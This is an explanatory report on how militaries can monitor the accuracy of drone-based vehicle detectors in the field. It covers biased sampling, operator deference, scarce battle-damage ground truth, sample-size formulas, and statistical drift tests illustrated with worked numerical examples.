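The difficult part is choosing which frames to send. One common rule is to send the detections with the lowest confidence scores, because they are often wrong and make useful training examples. However, this rule misses confident errors. If the enemy sets out decoys that the detector confidently labels as vehicles, the people monitoring it will not receive those detections.

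| | Before decoys | After decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among 1,000 low-confidence detections | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong among 9,000 high-confidence detections | 450 | 1,350 |
| Error rate in a low-confidence sample | 40% | 40% |
| Error rate in a random sample | 8.5% | 17.5% |

Analysts who see only low-confidence detections would conclude that nothing had changed, even though the number of errors had doubled. They would also greatly overestimate the overall error rate. In a random sample of 200 detections, the expected number of errors would rise from 17 to 35.

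A drone can favour uncertain detections and still support a fair estimate, provided every detection has some chance of selection and the log records that chance. Each error in the sample then counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated errors = Σ 1/pᵢ

where the sum runs over the errors found and pᵢ is the chance that the drone would send detection i. If it sends one in 4 low-confidence detections and one in 40 of the others, analysts could expect to find 100 low-confidence errors and about 11 confident ones before the decoys appear. Multiplying by 4 and 40 gives about 850 errors, the correct total. The method fails for any detection that the drone would never send, which is why some random selection has to remain.

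The random share also needs to include frames without detections, because a missed vehicle may have no confidence score for a rule to use.

### Federated methods

Each unit in a federated scheme reviews its own detections and sends the totals. If unit k finds cₖ correct detections among the nₖ it reviews, the overall figure is the same as if analysts had pooled all the reviews:

precision = Σcₖ / Σnₖ

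Suppose three units review 200, 200 and 100 detections and find 180, 170 and 40 correct. Overall precision is 390/500, or 78 percent, but the separate totals show that precision is far lower at the third unit. Central staff cannot see why, because the images stay with the unit. The totals are also comparable only if all the reviewers apply the same rules.

The totals themselves may be sensitive, since they can show how many targets a unit is finding. Cryptographic methods can hide each unit's totals and reveal only the sum, but the monitors would know that overall precision was 78 percent and not which unit had the problem.

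Units can also train a model together. A central server sends out the current model, and each unit trains a copy on its own labelled data and sends back the parameter changes. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to units with more data, and repeats the process over many rounds. An update for a detector with 25 million parameters, at four bytes each, is 100 MB and would take about 13 minutes to send over the drone's link.

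Joint training can improve a model but does not measure its accuracy, so the units still need to test each new version. Some security problems also remain, because an attacker who obtains an update can sometimes reconstruct training images from it, and central staff cannot inspect the original data for tampering.

### Classification and access

Even when data reaches a central store, the people who need it may not be allowed to see it. The cloud that Buck describes can hold data classified up to SECRET//NOFORN, which means secret and closed to foreign nationals. An allied developer could not use data marked this way to check a shared model. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems also warns that companies may use their own labels and formats, and may refuse to share important data with government testers. Contracts can address such refusals.

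Ukraine has tried to reduce this problem by bringing developers' models to the data. In January 2026 it introduced the Dataroom, a secure environment where Ukrainian companies can train and validate algorithms, according to *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026). Another Ukrainian platform, Avengers AI Labs, holds millions of images and other data from cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Britain became the platform's first foreign partner in August. Up to 12 British companies can train models there, but the data may not leave the protected system, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

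A similar arrangement could help with monitoring, because a developer could test a fielded model on recent combat footage without taking a copy of the footage. The result would apply to the cameras, terrain and targets in that footage, so a British developer would still need data from British forces to know how the model performs for them.

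## What operator corrections reveal about accuracy

Operators react to a detector's output throughout a mission, and each reaction can serve as a label. If the software logs how they respond to each bounding box, analysts can collect thousands of judgements without hiring annotators. But these labels are ambiguous because operators are trying to complete the mission rather than score the model.

### How an action becomes a label

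| Operator's action | Label a monitor might record | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the box | Correct detection | The operator trusted the model or was in a hurry |
| Rejects the box | False alarm | The vehicle is real but irrelevant, or already known |
| Changes the type, such as truck to tank | Right place, wrong type | The operator guessed from a poor image |
| Ignores the box | None | The operator was busy or never saw it |
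| Draws a new box | Missed vehicle | The operator mistook something else for a vehicle |

Changing a box's type is the most informative operator action because it records both the error and a proposed right answer. Ignored boxes are the hardest to interpret. Suppose operators accept 540 of 1,000 boxes, reject 60 and ignore 400. Precision is 90 percent if analysts exclude the ignored boxes, 94 percent if they count them as correct and 54 percent if they count them as false alarms.

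An operator who accepts a model's detection confirms at most what the model reported, such as a vehicle at a certain place. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Project Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The vehicle was real, so a monitor would score the detection as correct regardless of who was inside. An approved strike is poor evidence about a model because it depends on judgements that the model did not make.

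### Why reviewing detections cannot measure recall

Suppose there are 1,000 real vehicles in an area, and the enemy introduces a new kind of camouflage.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Detections | 700 | 389 |
| Correct detections | 630 | 350 |
| False alarms | 70 | 39 |
| Missed vehicles | 370 | 650 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 63% | 35% |

Even if operators judged every box perfectly, they would accept 90 percent of the boxes both before and after the change. The model draws no boxes around the 280 additional vehicles it misses, so operators have nothing to reject. The number of detections falls by 44 percent, but it would fall by the same amount if the enemy had withdrawn 444 vehicles and the model still found 63 percent of the rest.

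Precision stays level here only because false alarms fall too, which could happen if many of them were trailers that the enemy also covered. If there were still 70 false alarms, precision would fall to 83 percent. Operators might notice that drop, but it would greatly understate the problem.

Letting operators draw boxes around vehicles the detector missed helps only if the operators look for those vehicles. *OpenVeil* (2026), a tool for hiding people's identities in video, logged a reviewer's decisions on 6,362 proposed boxes. The reviewer removed 1,763 as false alarms but added only 18, and spent a median of 0.6 seconds on each frame. The detector may have missed very few people, since the reviewer found nobody missing from the test set. But a reviewer who didn't search the frames would have left a similar record. Someone would have to search randomly chosen footage to find out which explanation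 is right.

### Deference and haste

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead people to accept a wrong output or overlook something the system did not flag.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested the first kind of error on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries.

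On the easier images, cadets switched to the AI's answer in about 8 percent of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 18 percent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 percent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent). A briefing about a model could therefore change how often operators accept its answers, even if its accuracy stays the same.

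The study also shows how hard it is to interpret a rejection. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 percent of the easier AI trials, but it appears to count every unchanged answer as a rejection. If so, the figure includes trials in which cadets had the right answer from the start. The experiment could not test whether people overlook things that the AI fails to flag, the error that would hide a fall in recall.

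Experts may be less prone to automation bias in their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Three of the nine that found it also tested experts this way, but their evidence of bias was much weaker.

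Some errors are also easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82 percent of mistyped figures, but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Operators might similarly reject a box around a rock but accept one that labels a civilian truck as military. Participants who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the acceptance rate could change only because a different shift is on duty.

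When operators rush, their actions can be even less informative. One officer who used Maven described quickly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) takes the account from Katrina Manson's book on the project. GZERO Media (2026) gives what seems to be the same account, of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first and could see little of the software's basis for flagging each target. Neither source reports how many of the accepted detections were wrong, and a long run of acceptances can come from either an accurate model or an inattentive operator.

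A simple formula shows how deference hides a loss of precision:

acceptance rate = pa + (1 − p)u

Here p is precision, a is the share of correct detections operators accept, and u is the share of wrong detections they accept. The table assumes a is 95 percent.

| | Acceptance rate at 90% precision | Acceptance rate at 70% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Careful operators (u = 20%) | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Deferential operators (u = 80%) | 93.5% | 90.5% |

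When precision falls by 20 points, the acceptance rate falls by 15 points with careful operators but only 3 with deferential ones. The deferential group's acceptance rate is also higher throughout, so a monitor comparing the two groups might conclude that the deferential group had the better model.

### Analysts who disagree or stop using the tool

Reviewers differ in skill as well as trust. People vary widely in how well they can tell faces apart, so some are much better than others at checking an AI's face matches, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Military analysts were about 84 percent accurate in US military testing, Tech Brew reports. If two analysts each judge 84 percent of boxes correctly and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 27 percent of the boxes. A change in the rejection rate may therefore come from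 a change of analyst.

Operators who distrust a tool may stop using it, and then they no longer supply labels. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off. The algorithms also flagged too many things, and analysts soon stopped using them. The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work. This person persuaded them to try again and helped adjust how the detections appeared on screen.

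A model can look better when some operators stop using it. Suppose two units review equal numbers of detections, and one accepts 90 percent while the other accepts 40 percent. The average acceptance rate is 65 percent. If the second unit switches the tool off, the average rises to 90 percent although the model hasn't changed. Monitors therefore need to track how many people use the tool as well as how often they accept its output.

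Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm's performance had degraded as the weather changed, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The algorithm still worked, but they knew it could be better, and they worked with its developers to improve it across different weather conditions. The corps already had regular contact with developers through a 90-day cycle of development and exercises.

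The soldiers could also tell the developers what they thought had caused the problem, which a count of rejections would not have shown. But the account comes from interviews with people involved in the programme, and it doesn't give the size of the loss, the time the repair took or the accuracy afterwards. It shows that attentive users can detect drift, but not how often they miss it. Drift may be easier to notice in an exercise, where the organisers know where the practice targets are.

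### Labels that earlier models suggested

Accepted detections, including any errors that operators let through, often become training data for the next model. The same labels can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 annotators, who marked the themes in quotations from community discussions. Some saw labels suggested by a language model and others did not. The researchers took the majority view of five annotators as the ground truth.

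The majority of labelers agreed with 40 percent of the language model GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, and with 81 to 87 percent when the suggestions were on screen. GPT-4's answers were the same in both comparisons, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its text suggestions. The labels were themes open to interpretation, so the effect may be smaller for vehicles in clear images, but a blurred shape under a net also leaves room for suggestion.

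Missing boxes also cause problems for a vehicle detector, because training usually treats any part of an image without a box as background. If annotators in the camouflage example only removed the model's false alarms, the new training set would include 350 vehicles labelled as vehicles and 650 labelled as background. Training on it would teach the next model to ignore the camouflaged vehicles. If testers built their test set the same way, a model that found only those 350 vehicles would appear to have a recall of 100 percent, when its true recall was 35 percent.

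### Remedies and their costs

A second independent reviewer can catch some of the first one's errors. If three analysts are each right 84 percent of the time, and the third reviews a detection only when the first two disagree, the final label would be right about 93 percent of the time. This takes an average of 2.27 reviews per detection. The gain would be smaller in practice, because a poor image can mislead all three.

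*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a less labor-intensive arrangement for moderating online videos. A person checks the model's less confident labels, and a second person joins only if the first disagrees with the model. If the first reviewer accepts an error out of deference to the model, nobody looks at it again. Adding models as reviewers helps little, because they often repeat the first model's label.

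Blind review hides the system's suggestion from the reviewer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) found that annotators accepted a proposed object type too readily, and measured the bias by comparing their answers with those from a version of the task that proposed no type. Reviewers who receive whole frames without any boxes can also find vehicles the system missed, but searching each frame from scratch is too slow for most live operations. A force could instead give a random share of recordings to analysts after the mission. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), a system for evaluating AI applications, uses a compromise in which reviewers see the suggested label but must choose one from a list instead of simply approving it.

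Planted test cases are images with known answers that supervisors mix into an operator's normal work. They measure a and u in the formula above, which then gives an estimate of precision:

p = (acceptance rate − u) / (a − u)

For the deferential operators with an acceptance rate of 90.5 percent, this gives (0.905 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80), or 70 percent, which is correct. But 50 planted false alarms would measure u, the rate at which operators accept false alarms, with a standard error of about six points. An error of that size in either direction would put the precision estimate as low as 50 percent or as high as 79 percent. For careful operators, the same error gives a range of only 67 to 72 percent. Planted cases can therefore reveal deference more easily than they can correct the precision estimate for it.

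Test cases also take up operators' time, and a false target could be dangerous in a live operation, so they are safer in training or post-mission reviews. Easy cases may not reveal much. Schroeder and colleagues included simple questions to check that annotators understood the task, and the failure rate did not differ significantly between annotators with and without suggestions, even though the suggestions strongly influenced answers to the other questions.

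Interfaces can also prompt operators for a reason, such as "not a vehicle", "wrong type" or "already known". This would resolve much of the ambiguity in a rejection, but the extra work can discourage operators from rejecting detections. Participants in a study by Beck and colleagues corrected fewer figures and accepted more errors when they had to enter the right figure after marking one as wrong. Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68 percent versus 66 percent, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but a monitor who relied on their corrections would have seen fewer of the AI's errors. Requiring a reason after acceptances as well as rejections would remove the incentive to accept, but it would slow operators down on every detection. Requiring one after a random share of both would take less time.

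## Estimating accuracy when the truth is scarce or late

Blind review removes an operator's deference to the model, but the reviewer still has only the image. Identifying a convincing decoy requires evidence from outside the image, which is scarce in combat.

### Why combat rarely yields ground truth

Most of a detector's outputs never get an independent check. Suppose it makes 1,000 detections in a month. Commanders might strike 50 of the objects, and assessors might reach a firm verdict on 20 of those. The rest stay unscored because the vehicles drove away or nobody had a reason to look again. The 20 are also a biased sample. Commanders prefer targets that several sources confirm, so precision is probably higher among struck targets than among all detections. Vehicles the model missed rarely enter the process.

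A visit to the site would settle many cases, but visits are rare. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) examines US military records of strikes on Islamic State and finds only one incident where US officials went to the site to collect evidence, a 2017 strike in Mosul that killed at least 101 civilians sheltering in a building. In other cases officials relied largely on video. They rejected reports of civilian casualties from two strikes in Tabqa, Syria, for insufficient evidence, although they had no footage of one strike and two minutes of footage of the other, partly obscured by heat and smoke.

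Large air campaigns leave even less time for checking. *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 10,000 military targets in Iran in under four weeks in 2026.

### How battle damage assessment works

Battle damage assessment is how militaries judge what a strike hit and what effect it had. According to Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?*, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the target still works and how the loss affects the enemy's wider system. They draw on satellite and drone images, intercepted communications, pilots' reports and people on the ground. An image of a collapsed building may arrive quickly, but confirming that it was the right building, or who was inside, often takes weeks.

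Someone monitoring a detector has a narrower question: was the object what the model said it was? An assessment may not answer it.

| What assessors find | What it says about the detection |
|---|---|
| Wreck of a tank | Correct |
| Remains of a wooden decoy | False alarm |
| Crater without a wreck | Unclear: the weapon missed, the enemy removed the tank or there was no tank |
| Large secondary explosion | Something there held fuel or ammunition, but it may not have been a tank |
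| No usable images | Nothing |

Assessors also compete for surveillance aircraft. RAND's review of how the US military handles civilian casualties reports that commanders in the campaign against Islamic State needed the same few aircraft to find targets, track friendly forces and support troops. Aerial video also cannot show what lies under a collapsed roof. Even when an assessment is finished, reviewers may be unable to read it. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes one stored on a classified network that the officials reviewing the incident could not access.

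### How often the assessments are wrong

NATO's 1999 air campaign in Kosovo is a useful case because teams inspected the ground afterwards. RAND's *Disjointed War* compares three counts of the Yugoslav equipment that NATO hit.

| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
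| NATO headquarters, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The counts differ partly because they measure different things. The June briefing did not specify whether the equipment it counted had been destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. NATO's September count required at least two sources to confirm that a weapon had landed on an apparently valid target. *Newsweek* used data from a team that had visited nearly all the reported sites and found little destroyed equipment. Its figure of 14 probably leaves out self-propelled guns, because Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament, lists 26 wrecks in this category, 14 of them tanks and 12 of them guns.

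If a detector had chosen the 93 targets in NATO's count, its precision would have been 100 percent under the two-source rule and 28 percent if assessors accepted only wrecks. The true figure could be anywhere between, or below 28 percent if some of the wrecks had other causes. NATO's assessors said that Yugoslav forces had quickly removed damaged equipment, but the other team found no drag marks, and RAND doubted that many wrecks had been removed. The two-source rule is also weak because it counts a pilot's report and the video from the same cockpit as two sources, and one decoy can fool both. In a third to a half of cases, NATO's assessors could not find a second source.

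Assessments from the air are particularly weak at finding harm to civilians. RAND cites a study of US operations in Afghanistan in 2010, in which video assessments missed civilian casualties in 19 of 21 cases where investigators on the ground later found them. The miss rate for all strikes may differ, because somebody had a reason to investigate those 21. In a US military review of the campaign against Islamic State, military sources identified 168 of the 191 incidents that the military accepted as credible, but reports from outsiders accounted for 58 percent of the casualties, so the outsiders' incidents must have been much larger on average. A monitor who used only military sources would have found most of the errors but missed many of the worst.

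Sometimes a target reported killed later turns up alive. US officials confirmed the death of the Islamic State recruiter Neil Prakash after a strike in 2016, but several months later he was found alive, trying to cross into Turkey.

The war with Iran shows how hard it is to estimate a percentage when nobody knows the original total. Stewart and colleagues reported in March 2026 that US intelligence was certain of the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, and that estimates of the pre-war stock ran from 2,500 to around 6,000. Destroying 1,000 missiles would be 40 percent of the lower figure but 17 percent of the higher one. Recall is similarly hard to estimate because nobody knows how many real vehicles there were.

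Damage estimates also depend on what is counted and when. In April, US intelligence assessed that about half of Iran's missile launchers were intact, according to Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues of CNN, though that total may have included buried launchers. Israeli officials excluded buried launchers and estimated that a quarter were operational, Ynet (2026) reported. By May, Iran had restored access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. A site that assessors had correctly recorded as out of action in March could have been working again by then.

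### How many checked cases a monitor needs

Suppose a detector's precision was 80 percent at validation, and analysts want to know if it has fallen to 70 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of declaring a change when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of noticing the fall if it is real. Testers call that second figure the power of the test. The number of checked detections they need is

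n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the old precision and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. If assessors can settle five cases a week, the waiting times are long.

| Fall in precision | Checked cases | Weeks at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 7 |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 27 |
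| 80% to 75% | 528 | 106 |

With 137 cases, analysts would raise the alarm if 100 or fewer were correct, and they would still miss one real fall in precision in five. The formula also assumes that the old precision is known exactly. If the old precision was estimated from an equally large test, each test would need about 294 cases. The cases also have to be independent, because 20 detections of the same parked truck provide little more information than one.

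A short run without errors is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for e gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3/n. At five checks a week, it takes six weeks to confirm 30 correct detections in a row, and the error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 cases without an error, or more than a year.

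### Auditing flagged and unflagged data separately

Analysts can get more from a small number of labels by choosing carefully what to label. In a stratified random audit, they divide the data into groups, label a random sample from each and scale the results up:

estimated real vehicles = Σ Nₕ(xₕ / nₕ)

Here Nₕ is the number of candidates in group h, nₕ is the number of these that analysts label, and xₕ is the number of labeled candidates that turn out to be real. In this example, analysts label 600 of 100,000 candidates.

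| Candidate's score | Candidates | Labelled | Real | Estimated real vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2,000 | 200 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Just below it | 8,000 | 200 | 10 | 400 |
| Far below it | 90,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is about 80 percent, and estimated recall is also 80 percent (1,600/2,000). A simple random sample of 600 would have contained only about 12 detections and 12 real vehicles, too few to estimate either rate.

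The recall estimate, however, is much less certain than the precision estimate. Finding no vehicles in 200 low-scoring candidates puts an upper limit of 3/200, or 1.5 percent, on the share that are vehicles, which is 1,350 vehicles among 90,000 candidates. Recall could therefore be as low as 1,600/3,350, or 48 percent. To bring that limit down to 200 vehicles, analysts would have to label about 1,350 candidates in the last group. The audit also leaves out any vehicle the detector never picked out as a candidate.

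### Reweighting old labels

Importance weighting reuses labels from earlier conditions. Each old case counts for more if its kind of scene has become more common, and for less if it has become rarer:

current precision ≈ (1/n) Σ wᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a false alarm, and wᵢ is the scene's share of current detections divided by its share of the old ones. Suppose analysts have 400 old labels, 300 from open ground with 90 percent correct and 100 from woodland with 60 percent correct. Old precision was 82.5 percent. If 70 percent of detections now come from woodland, the weights are 0.4 for open ground and 2.8 for woodland, and the estimate falls to 69 percent.

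Reweighting makes the estimate less certain. The effective number of labels is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which here is about 192 instead of 400. If the force moves to a desert, the method can't be used because there are no old desert labels to reweight. It also assumes that precision within each kind of scene has stayed the same, so it can correct for a move into woodland but not for new decoys there.

### Choosing the most informative cases

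Active testing picks the cases that analysts should label next. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed ways to choose these cases and to remove the bias that choosing them creates. The simplest correction is the same inverse weighting that gives a fair estimate from a drone's selected frames. For M labels out of N detections, it gives

error rate = (1/M) Σ eᵢ / (Nqᵢ)

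where eᵢ is 1 if detection i was wrong and 0 if it was right, and qᵢ is the chance that any one draw selects it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 detections look doubtful and half of them are wrong, while 5 percent of the other 900 are wrong. If a quarter of the draws come from the doubtful group, each error there counts as 0.4 and each error elsewhere as 1.2. The estimate averages 9.5 percent, the correct figure, and 100 labels chosen this way are worth about 132 random ones.

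That saving is modest, and a new form of deception can reverse it. If the selection rule treats the model's classification of a decoy as almost certainly correct and picks the decoy at a fiftieth of the normal rate, most samples will contain no decoys. When one does appear, it counts as 50 errors. Kossen and colleagues tested their methods on standard image collections such as Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, where a label is available for every image. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes the usual setting as a pool of cases that would cost too much to label in full. In combat, some labels cannot be obtained at all, and a method that keeps selecting those cases will end up with labels only for the easy ones.

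### Correcting a second model's labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a second, usually larger model to judge every detection, and then uses a few human labels to correct its average:

precision = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the second model's average verdict on all N detections, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The second is the average of the analysts' labels, yᵢ, minus the model's verdicts on a random sample of n detections. Suppose the second model accepts 76 percent of 10,000 detections. Analysts thoroughly check a random sample of 100 and find 70 correct, but the model accepted 77 of the same 100. The correction is −7 points, so the estimate is 69 percent.

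If the second model disagreed with the analysts on 13 of the 100, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, compared with 9 points from the 100 labels alone. Matching that precision with labels alone would take about 165 of them. If the analysts' labels are right and their sample is random, the result is unbiased even when the second model makes the same mistakes as the first. Shared mistakes only make the method less useful, because the estimate then depends more on the correction.

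### Comparing two sensors

Capture-recapture began as a way to count wild animals and needs no complete search. Suppose a camera and a radar cover the same area. The camera's detector finds 60 vehicles, the radar finds 50, and 40 appear in both sets. If the two sensors miss vehicles independently, then

total vehicles ≈ 60 × 50 / 40 = 75

camera recall ≈ 40 / 50 = 80%

The result depends heavily on the two sensors missing vehicles independently of each other. If another 25 vehicles stand in dense woodland where neither sensor can detect them, the counts remain 60, 50 and 40, and the estimate of recall remains 80 percent, although true recall is 60 percent. Enemies have good reason to seek cover that defeats both sensors, so in war the method will tend to overstate recall. If vehicles move between the two passes and analysts fail to match them, the overlap shrinks and the method understates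 recall. The method also counts a decoy that fools both sensors as a real vehicle.

### When labels arrive late

A sample collected over 27 weeks measures average precision for the whole period. Suppose precision was 80 percent until four weeks ago and has been 60 percent since. The average is 77 percent, which looks like normal variation. Analysts could use only the last four weeks, but at five cases a week they would have 20 cases and a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

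Delays in verification make this worse, because an estimate can be accurate for last month's enemy and wrong for this month's.

Cases that assessors can verify quickly also differ from those that take longer. Vehicles in open ground, for example, may be easy for the model to detect and for assessors to verify. Suppose a week's 100 detections divide as follows.

| | Detections | Verified after | Correct |
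|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 60 | One week | 54 |
| Under trees or in buildings | 40 | Two months | 22 |

Precision appears to be 90 percent after a week but turns out to be 76 percent two months later. If this happens with every batch, a chart of the latest figures will always show a recent improvement, even if nothing has changed. Analysts can avoid this error by comparing batches at the same age, such as this week's early results with last month's early results. They can also use older batches to estimate the slow group's missing results, but then part of the estimate describes past performance.

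Some cases will never be resolved. Suppose a model makes 100 detections, and assessors confirm 54 of the 60 in the open but never resolve the 40 under trees. The model's precision could then be anywhere from 54 to 94 percent. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives 90 percent, which is accurate only if the model is as precise under trees as in the open. Monitors should therefore report the unresolved share next to the estimate.

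### Substitutes for ground truth

A force can also test the model where it already knows the answer.

| Substitute | Source of the truth | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Organisers know where each unit is | An enemy that is trying to survive |
| Instrumented range | Trackers on vehicles report their positions | New terrain and most enemy equipment |
| Planted target | Staff record where they put it | The habits and surroundings of real enemy units |
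| Synthetic data | Software creates the image and its label together | Anything that its designers did not know about |

Exercises test the whole system, including tired operators and poor radio links. But the opposing side usually drives friendly vehicles, and it may not know or care how the detector works. A two-week exercise also covers only one season.

Instrumented ranges give the best measurement of recall, because trackers on the vehicles show every one that the model missed. Ten tracked vehicles and 20 drone passes produce 200 scored sightings in a day, but these are far from 200 independent cases because they show the same ten vehicles in familiar scenery. The score will also be too high if the training set included footage from the same range.

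A force can test a detector in the real theatre by planting targets at known positions. Its own vehicles may be the easiest to use, because many already report their positions and nobody has to enter enemy territory. If a drone passes over 40 friendly trucks and the detector finds 34, recall on those trucks is 85 percent in the current weather with the current sensor. Commanders care more about recall on the enemy's hidden tanks, which the trucks do not resemble, but a fall in recall on the trucks would still be informative. If recall on the trucks holds steady while detections of enemy vehicles halve, the enemy has probably withdrawn or changed how it hides, and a dirty lens is an unlikely cause.

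Synthetic data offers perfect labels in any quantity, but its results may not carry over to the field. For example, the RAND team's adversarial patches worked in digital images but not in the desert. Overestimating accuracy in the field is more dangerous, and synthetic data can cause this because a simulator contains only the disguises its designers have already seen.

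## Detecting drift statistically without labels

Exercises and friendly trucks provide few labels, but a fielded detector produces unlabelled data on every flight. Label-free monitors compare a batch of this data with a reference batch from a time when the model worked well. They can do this at several points between the camera and the operator's screen.

| What the monitor compares | Example | What it can miss |
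|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Brightness of the frames | Small targets, which barely affect a whole frame |
| Internal features | Numbers the network computes just before its output | Details that the network ignores |
| Outputs | Share of candidates labelled as vehicles | Errors that cancel out |
| Confidence | Average score | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between models | Share of candidates on which two versions differ | Errors that both versions make |

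The detection rates below come from civilian aerial and satellite images, everyday photographs, sea radar, medicine and commerce. None comes from military imagery, so a force would have to measure its own rates before relying on a drift alarm.

### Comparing two batches

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the confidence score. For every value x, it takes the share of each batch at or below x, written F(x), and finds the largest gap between the two shares:

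D = maxₓ |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the reference scores and the new scores. If both batches come from the same distribution, D exceeds about 1.36√((n + m)/nm) only 5 percent of the time, where n and m are the batch sizes. With 1,000 reference detections, that limit is about 0.34 for 16 new detections and 0.18 for 64. If 30 percent of the reference scores and 50 percent of the new scores are below 0.6, and the gap is no larger at any other score, then D is 0.20, which raises an alarm with 64 new detections but not with 16.

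A network may have hundreds of internal features, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. Testing 512 features separately at the 5 percent level would produce about 26 false alarms per batch. Dividing the 5 percent by 512 solves this, but it raises the limit for a batch of 64 to about 0.29, so the gap of 0.20 would go undetected.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the features together. It uses a similarity measure k, which is 1 for two identical images and close to 0 for very different ones:

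MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are reference images, and y and y′ are new ones. If average similarity is 0.60 within the reference batch, 0.58 within the new batch and 0.50 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. To test whether that is large, software mixes the two batches, splits them at random and recalculates the result, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those splits give 0.18 or more, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

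Another approach is to train a second model to tell old images from new ones. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) describes tests of this type, which infer drift from the second model's accuracy. If the old and new images are alike, the second model can only guess, and on 200 images it has not seen, half old and half new, it would score above 56 percent less than 5 percent of the time. Analysts can also look at the images it most confidently classifies as new, which may show what changed.

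Detection depends on the choice of test as well as the batch size. Almansour and Tonguz compared several tests on an aerial-scene model whose accuracy had fallen from 98 to 84 percent. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the squared gaps between the two curves, detected the shift reliably with only 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance seldom detected it with small batches. The pattern varied between models and datasets, so the best test in one theatre may not be the best in another. Almansour and Tonguz measured detection only on shifted batches, so their results do not show how often each test would raise a false alarm.

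### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A detected difference does not tell analysts how much accuracy has changed. If the model is calibrated, its own scores provide an estimate:

accuracy ≈ (1/N) Σ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the confidence of output i. For the vehicle detector, the average score of the boxes estimates precision. Recall needs the candidates below the threshold too. Suppose 100 boxes have an average score of 0.90, and 900 other candidates have an average of 0.02. The scores imply 90 real vehicles in the boxes and 18 outside them, so estimated recall is 90/108, or 83 percent. But if 60 of the low-scoring candidates are tanks under a new kind of netting, with scores of 0.01, true recall is about 54 percent. The estimate does not change because the model is confident that the netting is background.

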